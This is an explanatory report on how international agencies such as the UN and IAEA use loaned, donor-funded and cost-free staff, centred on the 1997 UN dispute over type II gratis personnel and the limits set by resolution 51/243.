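# Loaned, donor-funded and cost-free staff in international agencies

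## How international agencies are staffed and who pays

Governments create international agencies by treaty to do work none of them could do alone. The United Nations (UN) is the best known. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is among the most technical. An agency's permanent staff, under its executive head, form its secretariat. As international civil servants, they answer to the agency and take no orders from any government, including their own.

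Governments and other donors pay for many of the people who work in international agencies. Some are on loan from a government, which continues to pay their salaries. Others hold an ordinary agency contract funded by a donor, usually a government. Agencies accept these people because they are short of money or specialists, and governments offer them for reasons that range from generosity to a wish for influence. An international body overseeing artificial intelligence would receive the same kinds of offers early on, since much of the expertise it needed would be concentrated in a few countries and companies.

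### What a secretariat does

Member states make the decisions at the UN. The staff have no vote, but they prepare the papers that delegates vote on and carry out the result. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Between internationalism and integrity* recounts how officials in the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor between the world wars, supported the diplomats with research, information and translation. The League's members wanted officials to do no more than this. One of their committees told the secretariat to collate the documents and prepare the ground for decisions, without suggesting what those should be.

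Carrying out decisions is hard to separate from making them. An official who drafts a paper setting out options for member states also decides which options to leave out. At the IAEA, inspectors judge which discrepancies in a country's nuclear accounts to investigate further, and the states on the agency's board depend heavily on what the inspectors report. Mandates can also lack detail. In July 1960 the Security Council authorised the UN Secretary-General, in a single paragraph, to give the government of the Congo military assistance. The government then split into rival centres of authority, each backed by some member states, and the paragraph offered little guidance on which of them to deal with. UN officials were already running an operation and had to act on some interpretation of the mandate.

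### The rule of independence and the Soviet objection

International agencies used loaned staff before an international civil service existed. The international bureaux of the years before 1914 relied on officials temporarily seconded by member countries. The first plan for the League of Nations was similar, with nine national secretaries who would each bring a national staff. Sir Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, instead created a staff whose members stopped serving their own countries while they worked for the League.

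The UN's founding treaty, the *UN Charter* of 1945, turned Drummond's practice into law. Under Article 100, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and each member state undertakes not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, following regulations that the General Assembly sets. The "paramount consideration" in hiring is to secure the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. Recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible must also receive "due regard", but it ranks below merit.

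These principles have spread well beyond the UN. In *The international civil service*, the legal scholar Tavadian (2024) checked the rules of 35 international organisations and found integrity, loyalty, independence and impartiality in almost all of them. Tavadian argues that the organisation acts as a buffer between officials and states, because officials owe their duties to the organisation and the organisation deals with the states. If a government could enforce duties against an official directly, in its own courts, it could use the threat of a lawsuit to get its way. This argument raises a problem for loans, because a loaned official who is still a government's employee has the direct legal tie to a state that the buffer is meant to prevent.

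The best-known attack on the idea of an impartial international official came from the Soviet Union. On 3 October 1960 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the UN General Assembly (*882nd Plenary Meeting*, 1960) that no single person could fairly interpret and execute the UN's decisions. He said the world had divided into capitalist, socialist and neutral states, each group with its own ethics, and one official's conscience could not serve all of them. He accused the then Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, of siding with the colonial powers in the Congo, but his argument did not depend on that accusation. He granted that the West would never trust a Secretary-General from a socialist country, and asked why the Soviet Union should then trust the West's candidate. He proposed an executive of three people, one for each group.

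Hammarskjöld replied the following May in a lecture at Oxford, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961). The lecture was partly a self-defence, and it is still the standard statement of the case for an independent service. It took up Khrushchev's remark, reported by the American journalist Walter Lippmann from an interview, that there are neutral countries but "no neutral men". Hammarskjöld agreed that officials have sympathies and ideals like anyone else, but said the Charter requires them to keep these out of their official acts, as judges must. An official facing a vague mandate can look to the Charter, international law and earlier resolutions, and can consult governments in private or through advisory committees. Some discretion remains even then, and Hammarskjöld conceded that its use depends entirely on the official's integrity.

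That concession partly supports Khrushchev's case, because outsiders cannot inspect a person's conscience. But the Soviet remedy looks worse. Khrushchev answered the objection that three executives would paralyse the UN by saying that their task would be to find decisions that took account of all three groups. That assumes the kind of agreement that governments had failed to reach over the Congo.

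Hammarskjöld also warned at Oxford that the terms of an official's appointment could be a subtler source of pressure. He argued that a national official seconded by a government for a year or two is in a different psychological position from a permanent official who plans no later career at home. In 1945, the commission that prepared the UN's first session had likewise doubted that people could put the international interest first while "detached temporarily from national administrations and dependent upon them for their future".

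Hammarskjöld thought a "reasonable number" of seconded officials did valuable work, especially on tasks that called for a diplomatic or technical background, provided that the UN kept them off assignments where their nationality might embarrass someone. He saw a danger in a secretariat with, say, more than a third of its staff on such short terms. In the lecture he gave no evidence for the figure of a third, and he based his claim about psychology on experience and common sense. Researchers have since surveyed loaned officials on the question.

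The UN now relies much less on the permanent appointments that Hammarskjöld defended and that were the rule in 1961. At the end of 2023, only about 25% of Secretariat staff held a permanent or continuing appointment and 66% were on fixed terms, according to *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), a report by ACABQ, the committee that advises the General Assembly on budgets and administration. A fixed-term contract does not make anyone a government's employee, but it means most UN staff have to think about where their next contract will come from.

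### Where the money comes from

The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (2024) sorts the revenue of UN organisations into assessed contributions, voluntary contributions with and without earmarking, and income from other activities. Member states must pay assessed contributions, which fund the regular budget. A formula based largely on capacity to pay sets each state's share, from 0.001% of the UN's regular budget up to a ceiling of 22%, which only the United States reaches. Separate assessments pay for peacekeeping. Voluntary contributions on top of these are called extrabudgetary funds, and they are earmarked when the donor specifies their purpose.

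Most of the UN system's money is now earmarked. Of the $68.3 billion it received in 2024, $41.4 billion was earmarked, $5.3 billion was voluntary but free of conditions, and $13.8 billion was assessed, according to Tamonan (2026), *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*, published by the development news site Devex. These totals include billions in emergency aid handled by humanitarian agencies such as the World Food Programme, so they overstate how far donors pay for the UN's core staff.

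Figures for the Secretariat itself come closer to the point. The United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), the Secretary-General's yearly report on staff, traces where the money for each person came from at the end of 2024:

| Source of funds | Staff | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | 12,711 | 37.0% |
| Peacekeeping budgets | 9,832 | 28.6% |
| Extrabudgetary funds | 9,042 | 26.3% |
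| Other assessed and jointly financed activities | 2,765 | 8.0% |

The extrabudgetary share was 22.3% in 2020. Among professional and senior staff, it had reached about a third by 2024, and it was 60% or more in five of the ten largest departments and offices, including the human rights office and the environment programme. In 2024 the Secretariat also recruited more outsiders into extrabudgetary posts (1,070) than into regular-budget ones (774), after a cash shortage led it to restrict regular-budget hiring.

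The source of a salary also determines whether the rule on geographical distribution applies. The UN gives each member state a "desirable range", the minimum and maximum number of posts that its nationals should hold. In late 2024 China had 152 people in such posts, below its range of 413 to 558, while Kenya had 88, above its range of 5 to 22. Only professional and senior posts on the regular budget count, excluding language posts. There were 5,127 posts that counted, in a Secretariat of about 35,000 staff. Donor-funded posts do not count, so their holders can come from an overrepresented country without adding to its total.

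Large payers can exert pressure by withholding assessed contributions as well as voluntary ones. The United States has signalled that it will pay a significant part of its 2026 dues on condition that the Secretary-General carries out nine reforms, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Cut to the quick* (2026). Withheld dues strain the whole organisation's finances, whereas an earmarked gift lets the donor choose the project, and sometimes the post.

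Staff cuts make it hard for managers to turn down a government's offer of a specialist at no charge. The General Assembly approved a UN regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, and IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that it largely follows the Secretary-General's proposal to cut resources by 15% and posts by almost 19%.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

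Organisations use the same names for different arrangements, and "secondment" is the most confusing example. In the UN's usage, a secondee is a staff member whom the UN appoints and pays, and who keeps a right to return to a government job. Elsewhere the word often means a loan, in which the person stays on the home employer's payroll. Asking who selects, pays, instructs and can dismiss the person, and who employs them afterwards, is safer than relying on the name.

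The table below compares six arrangements on these questions. "Type II loan" is the UN's term for a person whom a government or other lender provides free of charge and who fits none of the older categories, such as interns. The General Assembly restricted such loans in 1997. A Junior Professional Officer (JPO) is a young professional on a temporary agency contract that a sponsoring government pays for. A cost-free expert is a specialist who works at the IAEA at a member state's expense, under one of several kinds of contract. The agency itself recruits the holder of an extrabudgetary post, and a donor funds the salary.

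| | Who selects | Who pays | Who instructs | Who can dismiss | Who employs the person afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career official | The agency | The agency, mostly from assessed contributions | The agency | The agency | Usually the agency, until retirement |
| UN secondee | The UN, but the government must agree to the release | The UN | The UN | The UN; the government can also refuse an extension | The home government |
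| Type II loan | The lender offers, the UN accepts | The lender; the UN covers official travel | The UN | The UN can end the loan, but only the lender can end the job | Usually the lender; the UN Secretariat may not hire the person for six months |
| JPO | Usually the sponsor and the agency together | The sponsoring government, through the agency | The agency | The agency | Nobody is bound to; some win agency posts |
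| Cost-free expert | The member state proposes, the IAEA accepts | The member state | The IAEA | The IAEA can end the assignment | Often the home employer |
| Holder of an extrabudgetary post | The agency | The donor, through the agency | The agency | The agency; the post may also end when the donor's money does | Nobody is bound to; the agency, if it finds the money |

On paper, staff in every category in the table take instructions only from the agency. The UN's rules for people on loan repeat the ban on outside instructions in Article 100 of the UN Charter almost word for word. Because this promise is common to every arrangement, it cannot be used to distinguish safe arrangements from risky ones. The arrangements differ in the columns for pay, dismissal and the next job.

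The organization that funds a person's salary is not always the one they depend on for their next job. The UN pays its secondees in full, but their future jobs depend on their government. United Nations guidance requires anyone who comes from a government job to join on secondment, unless they can show that the government has accepted their resignation, and every extension needs the government's agreement. A donor funds the salary of someone in an extrabudgetary post, but has no job waiting for them and may never have met them. Someone on a type II loan depends on the lender for both their salary and their next job. The United Nations' *Restrictions on use* describes a six-month ban on joining the Secretariat, which stops governments from using a loan as a way into a permanent post but also makes the lender the obvious next employer.

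### What could go wrong

Hammarskjöld was concerned about divided loyalty. An official with a job to go back to may soften a finding or drop an awkward question, even if nobody at home asks for it. If this concern is sound, the effect should be strongest among loaned staff and secondees, and weakest among career officials.

Donors can alter an agency's priorities even when the staff they fund are loyal to the agency. Suppose a government pays for four posts on a subject it cares about, and the agency fills them with able and scrupulous people. The agency now does more work on that subject than its members voted for, and perhaps less on one that no donor wants to fund. Evidence of the change would be in budgets, work programmes and what happened to the posts when the donor lost interest, rather than in interviews with the four staff.

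Staff on loan may also leak information. The UN's instruction on loans forbids them to pass unpublished information to any government, except in the course of duty or with permission. But when the loan ends, they take everything they have learned back to an employer who may want to hear it, and the UN can no longer end the loan as a penalty. This may hardly matter in an office that drafts reports on trade. Inspectors, however, see the inside of weapons plants and the trade secrets of companies, and a state that suspects them of reporting to a rival has a reason, or at least an excuse, to keep them out. Permanent staff can leak too, so each case depends on whether the loan made the leak more likely.

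## How governments came to lend staff to the United Nations in the 1990s, and the dispute it caused

The UN calls people who work for it at no charge "gratis personnel". For decades these had included interns, associate experts and technical cooperation experts, known as type I, who caused little controversy. By October 1996 more than 400 people were working for the UN Secretariat on a newer kind of loan, type II, while governments or other outside employers paid their salaries. Member states argued over these loans because the people on them were doing work that member states had ordered the Secretariat itself to do, such as planning peacekeeping missions and investigating war crimes. The dispute came to a head in March 1997 in the Fifth Committee, where all member states discuss the UN's budget and staffing.

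### Mandates without posts

In November 1996, Denis Halliday, the UN's head of personnel, told the committee that demand for loaned military officers had been growing since the UN's operation in Cambodia, which ended in 1993 (United Nations press release, 1996). New missions quickly needed planners and supply officers at headquarters, and the General Assembly had not funded enough posts for them. Of the 392 people then in the Department of Peacekeeping Operations, 55 held posts on the regular budget, 222 held posts funded by a levy on the missions' own budgets, and 115 were military officers on loan.

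According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 49th Meeting* (1997), the UN's Controller, Jean-Pierre Halbwachs, said the UN accepted type II loans because it needed people fast when a mission or tribunal started up, and because its resources did not always match the programmes it had to deliver. Member states had created that mismatch through the General Assembly, which had told the Secretary-General to save about $154 million from the 1996–97 budget while still carrying out every mandated activity in full. ACABQ, the Assembly's advisory committee on budgets, called this a dilemma that was "not entirely the fault of the Secretary-General" in the United Nations' *Second to Tenth Reports on the Programme Budget for the Biennium 1996-1997* (1999).

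Recruitment was slow even where posts existed. The Security Council created a tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia in May 1993. The Congressional Research Service's *Bosnia War Crimes* notes that the tribunal started slowly, partly because judges and prosecutors were hard to find. A second tribunal, for the genocide in Rwanda, was similarly slow to fill its posts.

The Assembly had also asked for loaned staff. Three of its resolutions encouraged the Secretary-General to invite governments to lend people for peacekeeping support, and another suggested borrowing national experts in disaster relief. For the Yugoslavia tribunal, resolution 48/251 invited further voluntary contributions and allowed gifts of personnel, as long as accepting them was compatible with the tribunal's impartiality and independence. Pakistan later complained that the Assembly's references to loans were vague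 and set no terms, and ACABQ found loaned staff in areas that no resolution mentioned.

Individual departments arranged the loans, and Halliday told delegates that the personnel office had not managed the intake. The Secretary-General described the results in a November 1996 report, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (United Nations, 1996), which a United Nations (1997) press release summarises. The Secretariat mostly accepted the people governments nominated, without checking their background or experience itself. Some loans were based on an exchange of letters with the government, and in some cases the UN had no agreement with the individual.

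### Counting the loans

The European Union counted 442 people on type II loans as of 31 October 1996. The table shows the European Union's figures beside two later counts, one that ACABQ gave the committee and one from the Secretary-General's May update, the United Nations addendum to *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997).

| Where they worked | 31 October 1996 | 30 January 1997 | 31 March 1997 |
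|---|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeping | 141 | 125 | 151 |
| Iraq weapons commission | 112 | 112 | not counted |
| Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | 87 | 87 | 85 |
| Humanitarian affairs | 64 | 66 | 71 |
| Elsewhere | 38 | 53 | 27 |
| Total | 442 | 443 | 334 |

The apparent fall of more than 100 by March resulted from a change in how the loans were counted. The Secretary-General left out the Iraq commission because it reported directly to the Security Council and had its own staffing regime, as the United Nations (1997) explained in a companion document. Counted the same way, the October total was 328, so the number of loans rose slightly.

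The peacekeeping figures vary for a similar reason. The October and March figures each include 17 people in the field, who appear to be counted under "elsewhere" in January. Some delegates counted only military officers, and others counted everyone. Even figures for the same date differ slightly. The Secretary-General's report listed 66 people in humanitarian affairs at the end of October, while the EU said there were 64.

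### Accountability to the Secretary-General

Tanzania made the main case against the loans on behalf of China and the Group of 77, then a bloc of 132 developing countries. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997), its delegate objected to the system, not to the integrity of the people on loan or the motives of the governments that sent them. The Secretary-General had reported that loaned staff mostly remained their governments' employees, that Article 100 of the Charter (the ban on outside instructions) did not apply to them, and that they were not accountable to him. Yet some of them ran units of the Secretariat, and some consulted member states on his behalf. The Philippines added that the UN could hardly hold junior staff to account when their supervisors were exempt.

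The legal gap was narrower than this suggests. The Secretary-General's report also noted that a signed agreement gave loaned staff duties very similar to those of regular staff, but the Secretariat had not always obtained one. Tanzania asked why it had not insisted on an individual contract for each person. The United States agreed that the staff rules on conduct, accountability and performance should bind people on loan, so the two sides were close to agreement on this point.

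Even when an officer has a UN contract, the home government still decides their next promotion. Turkey, which had lent four officers, gave the fullest answer to the concern about divided loyalty, in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 51st Meeting* (1997). It said that its officers worked under UN supervisors and answered to them. It also argued that more than a million soldiers had served in peacekeeping operations without compromising their impartiality, so there was no reason to expect a few hand-picked professionals at headquarters to compromise theirs. As proof of supervision, Turkey mentioned that the UN's Military Adviser sent it a performance report on each officer every year, but the home government still decided how that report would affect the officer's career. The comparison with troops in the field is not very reassuring either, since a soldier on patrol has fewer chances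 to shape a UN decision than an officer who drafts mission plans.

Cuba made the most serious accusation, that certain governments used loans to infiltrate the Secretariat, influence its decisions and obtain information in sensitive areas. The president of the staff union, Rosemarie Waters, made a milder claim, that the loyalties of loaned staff would "logically" lie with whoever paid them. No one in the debate named a loaned officer who had taken orders from home or passed on a document. But the United States volunteered that people on loan had gained insight into the UN and "brought back" that insight to their governments, which it considered a benefit.

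### Who got to lend

Pakistan said that 125 of the 143 military personnel in the peacekeeping department were on loan, and that this meant a handful of member states had in effect taken over the department's work as subcontractors. Loaned officers made up about 29% of the department's total staff, based on the Controller's numbers from four months earlier. Civilians on UN contracts still outnumbered them, but the UN got very little military advice from anyone except officers on government payrolls.

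Tanzania argued that the system virtually excluded developing countries, because only a government that could afford to keep an officer in New York could lend one. The Secretary-General's report supports the general point, since developed countries had provided 80% of gratis personnel. Developing countries were better represented in peacekeeping than Tanzania's argument suggests. By its own count, members of the Group of 77 had supplied 32 of the 125 people there, or about a quarter. By the end of March, Argentina was lending the peacekeeping department eight people, one more than Germany, and Brazil was lending seven. The poorer troop-contributing countries were largely absent, and Uruguay complained that the countries sending troops seemed to have no connection with the people who ran the department.

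The tribunals fit Tanzania's description much better. Tanzania counted 63 loaned positions there, only one of them from a member of the Group of 77. The gap between 63 and the usual figure of 87 may be due to people lent by non-governmental organisations. Eight countries, none of them African, had people on loan at the Rwanda tribunal in March 1997. The Netherlands had 15 there, the United States seven and Canada six, and Dutch money paid for the Canadians.

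Donors could have widened the range of nationalities by paying for officers from poorer countries, and the UN had set up a trust fund for this purpose. By the end of October 1996, two donor governments had sponsored four people from three developing countries.

Several delegations also complained that people on loan held senior posts, but the March figures for peacekeeping headquarters do not support this. None of the 134 people on loan there ranked as director or above, and only four were at P-5, the grade just below director. Most were in the middle grades. Middle-ranking officials can still have considerable influence over a plan or a contract, so the complaint is stronger if it is about sensitive work rather than rank. Egypt objected to loaned staff working in internal oversight, and the Philippines objected to them working in procurement, where they might face a conflict of interest.

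The Secretary-General reported that when the Secretariat asked some governments to propose candidates for vacant posts that the UN would pay for, they replied that they would rather lend someone. Pakistan said this raised serious questions about their motives, and Cuba called it conclusive evidence of a double standard. There may be innocent explanations, such as an army's reluctance to release a good officer to another employer, or a government's belief that a loan would be quicker to arrange. But the UN was already paying 19 military officers in the department in November 1996, so such appointments were possible, and a shortage of money cannot explain why a government would turn down a salary that the UN was offering. A loan let the government choose the person and keep the officer on its own payroll. The Secretary-General did not say how many governments gave this answer.

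### Scarce skills and speed

The United States said that the peacekeeping department needed expertise that only experienced, serving officers could provide. It also doubted that normal recruitment would have filled the posts in time, and thought that the delay might have put missions in jeopardy. The Secretary-General had similarly reported that, without loaned staff, the Secretariat could not have carried out its recent mandates on time in military planning, disarmament, humanitarian aid and the tribunals.

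The argument that the UN needed to borrow scarce skills holds for roughly half of the loans at peacekeeping headquarters. In March 1997 the Planning Division had 37 of the 134 people on loan, the round-the-clock Situation Centre had 16 and the Military Adviser's Office had 13, and a military background was plainly useful in all three. Another 36 worked in logistics and communications, where the case is arguable. It is harder to see why the UN needed to borrow the 24 people in financial management and support services, or the three in personnel management. Eleven of the 134 were in the General Service category, which covers clerical and support work. Pakistan asked what specialisation the Field Administration and Logistics Division required, given that all 56 people there were on loan (presumably Pakistan meant the military staff). The United States accepted that regular staff could fill some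 of these positions.

The need for speed justifies a loan less well after two or three years than in the first months of a mission. The UN's peacekeeping spending had fallen from $3.5 billion in 1994 to a projected $1.3 billion for the year to June 1997, yet Halbwachs described significant growth in loans over the previous two or three years. Some of the growth was in the tribunals and other offices, and planning work at headquarters need not shrink in step with spending in the field. Even so, the use of loans had not declined as the emergency eased. The Secretary-General reported that loaned staff were increasingly doing continuing work alongside the regular staff, and that the UN could no longer carry out some of its activities without them. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, warned of a "natural bureaucratic tendency" for such temporary arrangements to become permanent.

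The tribunals were the defenders' best example. They were new, they needed criminal investigators and prosecutors, whom the Secretariat had never employed, and they could lose witnesses and evidence while waiting for a recruitment round. The United States agreed to contribute personnel to the Yugoslavia tribunal in an exchange of letters in September 1994 (United Nations, 1999). By October 1996 the Yugoslavia tribunal had 55 people on loan and the Rwanda tribunal 32. The EU, citing the Secretary-General's reports on the tribunals, told the committee that the prosecutor's office could not have achieved its results without the loaned lawyers and investigators, and no delegation disputed this.

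Prosecution is also the work in which outside influence would do the most damage. Governments with their own policies on the wars in Yugoslavia were supplying some of the people who investigated those wars. Non-governmental organisations supplied 25 of the 51 people on loan to the Yugoslavia tribunal in March 1997, which spread the risk of influence beyond governments but did not remove it. Nobody in the debate alleged that a loan had biased a case. ACABQ's objection was about money and permanence. Member states had agreed to fund the tribunals through assessed rather than voluntary contributions, so the budget ought to include every position filled by a loaned person. The Yugoslavia tribunal was by then nearly four years old, and its loans were becoming difficult to describe as help with starting up.

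### What free staff cost

The UN still had to spend money on loaned staff. The Secretary-General's report estimated that the salaries of 124 loaned military officers, which their governments paid, came to about $12.5 million a year at UN rates. The UN paid about $17,900 per officer for offices, telephones, supplies and secretarial help. This was equal to 18% of the salaries, or about 20% with official travel. Furniture, computers and building work cost another $12,800 per officer, which brought the UN's spending to 33% of the salaries.

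Pakistan took this to mean that the UN was paying 33% of the officers' cost. In fact the UN was spending a third as much as the governments were, or roughly a quarter of the combined total. The figure is also too high for anyone who stayed several years, since the UN would not buy a new desk and computer each year. A military officer on a UN contract would need a desk too, so the support costs were an extra burden only if the work would otherwise have been left undone.

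That last point led to the dispute over the 13% charge. When a donor paid for a technical assistance project, the UN added 13% for overheads so that the regular budget would not subsidise the project. Another United Nations addendum to *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997) traces the rate to a 1980 Assembly resolution. An earlier study had put the real overhead at about 22.5%. Because the Secretariat had no rules for type II loans, it often applied its rules for technical assistance experts and asked lenders for 13% of the value of the loaned person's services. Some paid, and others refused or obtained a waiver.

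The United States said it was unrealistic to charge a government for help that the UN had requested and the government was already paying for, and that the charge had no proper legal basis for type II loans. Cuba thought the 13% charge was not excessive, since the lending government learned about the UN and its staff received training. Japan, a developed country that sided with the critics on much else, thought it unfair for all member states to share the indirect costs.

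The Secretary-General's addendum offers a sensible basis for deciding when to charge lenders for support costs. If a loaned officer fills a post the Assembly has already budgeted for, the budget covers those costs and the loan saves the members a salary, so a charge makes little sense. If the post is unbudgeted, as it was for many of the peacekeeping loans, the other members end up paying support costs they never approved. Yet the EU wanted no charge for work that the Assembly had mandated but not yet budgeted, where the argument for charging was strongest. At the rates in the Secretary-General's report, a 13% charge would have brought in about $13,000 a year for each officer, less than the recurring cost of $17,900. The dispute continued after the debate, and in September 1997 the United States and the UN still disagreed over these "administrative taxes" on loaned tribunal staff, according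 to IWPR's *American Commitment To The War Crimes Tribunal* (1997).

Replacing the loans with paid posts would have cost much more than supporting them. A United Nations (1997) press release reports that the American delegate put the cost of 450 loaned staff at some $40 million, which is close to what their salaries would have been at UN rates. The United States said it could not accept a result that broke the budget ceiling. Tanzania had anticipated objections to funding the posts earlier in the meeting, and pointed out that the UN had in the past budgeted for more than 70,000 troops and that peacekeeping alone would cost about $1.2 billion in 1997. The $40 million is a little over 3% of that sum. Member states could have afforded the posts, but some of the largest contributors did not want to pay for them through assessments.

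Governments that lent staff had a financial reason to prefer lending. Excluding the Iraq commission, the United States had 37 people on loan in March 1997, worth perhaps $3.7 million a year at the average salary for the military officers. If the UN had funded all 334 posts itself, the US share would have been around $8 million a year, since the country then paid about a quarter of the regular budget. The American delegate denied that the objection was simply about keeping the US assessment down, and said that full funding could end the use of gratis personnel altogether.

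Critics noted that some of the governments most eager to lend staff also pressed hardest for cuts. The Philippines said that some governments behind on their dues still found the money to lend staff. On 17 March, the last day of the general debate, the new Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, told the same committee that he would propose abolishing about 1,000 posts, according to a United Nations (1997) press release. James Jonah of Sierra Leone asked how anyone who thought the Secretariat bloated could want more loaned staff in it. Singapore had argued five days earlier that the loans were a symptom of the financial crisis, and that restricting them would not produce any money and would only leave important work undone.

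### An interim freeze

Almost everyone in the debate wanted clearer rules, but they disagreed about how strict the rules should be. The Secretary-General proposed 11 guidelines and promised to accept loans only exceptionally, for specialised and temporary tasks. ACABQ went further in a United Nations report (1997). It wanted each budget to show every position, however funded, and the Secretariat to fill approved positions by normal recruitment. It would have allowed loans only for an urgent start-up or expansion before the Assembly had approved a budget, and afterwards only for very specialised skills that the Secretariat lacked.

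ACABQ also wanted the value of a loan for budgeted work to reduce every member's assessment, rather than benefit the lender alone. Pakistan wanted no loaned staff at headquarters. Canada thought seeking approval in advance would be too slow in an emergency, and the United States said it could not join a consensus based on ACABQ's recommendations.

On 27 March the committee put off the choice by adopting an interim decision without a vote (United Nations, *Report of the Fifth Committee*, 1997). The Secretary-General was not to increase the number of loaned staff doing mandated work. If he urgently needed expertise that the UN did not have, he could still borrow it for a very limited period, but he had to approach all member states, not just the usual lenders. He reported in May that the number had not risen since the Assembly endorsed the decision on 3 April. Later that year the Assembly set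 lasting limits in resolution 51/243.

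## The 1997 limits on gratis personnel and what followed

On 15 September 1997 the General Assembly adopted resolution 51/243, which still governs type II loans, without a vote. The Fifth Committee had approved the text three days earlier, and the Group of 77 then withdrew a rival draft, according to a United Nations (1997) press release. The resolution strictly limits when the UN may borrow staff. The rules that followed put much looser limits on the work those staff may do, and they do not cover several groups of loaned staff.

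### What the Assembly decided

In the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997), the Secretary-General went through the resolution's opening paragraphs, which deal with funding. Under these paragraphs, loaned staff are not a substitute for people the UN should be recruiting to authorised posts, which are posts the Assembly has approved for mandated work. Member states must finance that work in the way the Assembly decides, so a government cannot cover part of it on its own terms by lending people. The UN should also not seek loaned staff for financial reasons.

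The ban on borrowing staff for financial reasons is difficult to enforce because it depends on motive. A department that cannot afford a logistics planner can truthfully say that it has none. The instruction that managers have followed since 1999 also omits the ban, although the resolution still binds them.

The Assembly then allowed type II loans in two situations. Once the Assembly has approved a budget, the Secretary-General may borrow expertise that the UN does not have, for "very specialized functions" and for a limited and specified period (the expertise exception). He may also borrow people for temporary and urgent help with a new or expanded mandate, until the Assembly decides how much money the mandate will get (the start-up exception). ACABQ had proposed almost exactly this in the spring. The United States said then that it could not join a consensus on those terms, but it let the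 resolution pass in September.

The critics got most of what they had asked for on conduct. According to the United Nations summary of the resolution, the Assembly told the Secretary-General to rewrite the draft guidelines so that Article 100 of the Charter applied to loaned personnel and they had the same obligations and responsibilities as staff. He also had to inform all member states whenever he needed loaned personnel, and to select them openly from as wide a range of countries as possible.

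The Assembly wanted quarterly reports, through ACABQ, as well as an annual one. In a later resolution, 57/281 B, it asked for information every two years on each person's nationality, length of service, department and functions, according to another United Nations summary. The change makes supervision slower, because quarterly reports let ACABQ question a loan while the person was still at work. The report on loans in 2022 and 2023 came out in November 2024, when many of those people had presumably left.

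### The rules for managers

The United Nations did not issue detailed rules until May 1999, in the administrative instruction *Gratis personnel* (ST/AI/1999/6). In the mid-1990s departments made their own arrangements and mostly took whomever a government nominated. Under the instruction, a department that foresees a need for specialised expertise must describe it to all member states, give them two months to nominate people, and judge the nominees by the UN's own recruitment standards. The lender signs an agreement based on a standard model, and the person on loan signs an individual undertaking. Tanzania had come close to demanding such an undertaking in 1997.

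A loan under the start-up exception may last until six months after the UN expects the Assembly to approve the budget. Because the limit depends on the expected date, a late budget does not extend the loan, and only the Assembly can allow more time. A loan under the expertise exception may last up to a year at first, and only if the UN does not need the expertise on a continuing basis. There is no maximum after that, but each time the department prepares a budget, the UN must consider whether the work is still too specialised to justify hiring its own staff. If the UN keeps deciding that it is, the loan could in principle go on for years.

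Either side can end a loan early with a month's written notice, without giving a reason. This gives the lender more power than the ban on outside instructions suggests, because a government that dislikes what its officer is doing at the UN can call the person home without issuing any instructions. The UN has less power over someone on loan than over a member of staff. If someone on loan commits a serious breach, the Secretary-General can bar the person from UN premises, but needs the lender's agreement to end the service before the notice period ends.

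People on loan may not take part in decisions about UN staff members' status, rights and entitlements. They also may not supervise UN staff, except that loaned managers may supervise the staff who directly support them. The instruction also bars people on loan from joining the Secretariat for six months after the loan ends, and the head of an office cannot waive this ban.

The instruction contains no general bar on sensitive work. If the work is specialised enough, people can still be loaned to internal oversight and procurement, which some delegations had opposed in the 1997 debate, or for war crimes investigations and military planning. The UN relies instead on each person's promise to follow only UN instructions and to keep its information confidential, even after the loan ends. Oddly, someone on loan may not approve a colleague's leave but may help to choose a supplier or assemble a criminal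 case. The restriction on supervision, which protects staff from a boss who does not answer to the UN in the usual way, does little to protect the UN's decisions from a lender's influence.

The lenders seem to have won the argument over overhead charges. Under the standard agreement for type II loans, the UN provides the office, equipment and support staff, and there is no percentage charge like the 13% that some lenders had refused to pay. Lenders of technical cooperation experts, who count as type I, do pay an administrative fee, now 14%.

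### Phasing out the loans, or renaming them

The Assembly had also told the Secretary-General to phase out existing loans that fit neither exception. According to his December 1997 plan, 204 people were on type II loans on 1 November, down from 334 at the end of March.

| Where they worked | 31 March 1997 | 1 November 1997 | Planned end of the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeping | 151 | 130 | 31 December 1999 |
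| Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | 85 | 59 | 30 June 1998, if the Assembly funded posts |
| Humanitarian affairs | 71 | 3 | None; the office would use type I loans |
| Elsewhere | 27 | 12 | Mostly by mid-1998 |
| Total | 334 | 204 | |

Humanitarian affairs accounted for just over half of the fall, and most of that was probably due to reclassification. The Secretary-General expected the humanitarian office to keep relying on a significant number of loaned staff. He described their work as purely technical and operational and placed them under a 1991 instruction on technical cooperation experts, which made them type I and exempt from the new limits. The November count also left out 80 members of a disaster assessment team whom the UN called on only when needed.

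The peacekeeping figures may overstate the fall as well. The March number included 17 people in the field, and it is unclear from the plan whether the November number also included field staff. If it did not, the number on loan at headquarters fell from 134 to 130. The clearest reduction was at the Rwanda tribunal, which had 32 people on loan in October 1996 and seven a year later. The Yugoslavia tribunal still had 52, three fewer than before.

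The largest exemption was for the United Nations Special Commission, which searched for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The 1999 instruction does not cover people whom governments lent to the commission under the regime in Security Council document S/22508 of April 1991. The commission had 112 people on loan in January 1997, and in September the European Union had expressed concern that the new limits might disrupt its work. The exemption resolved that concern, but it also meant that the rules on nomination, supervision and length of service did not apply to the inspectors, whose work gave them unusual access to a state's military secrets.

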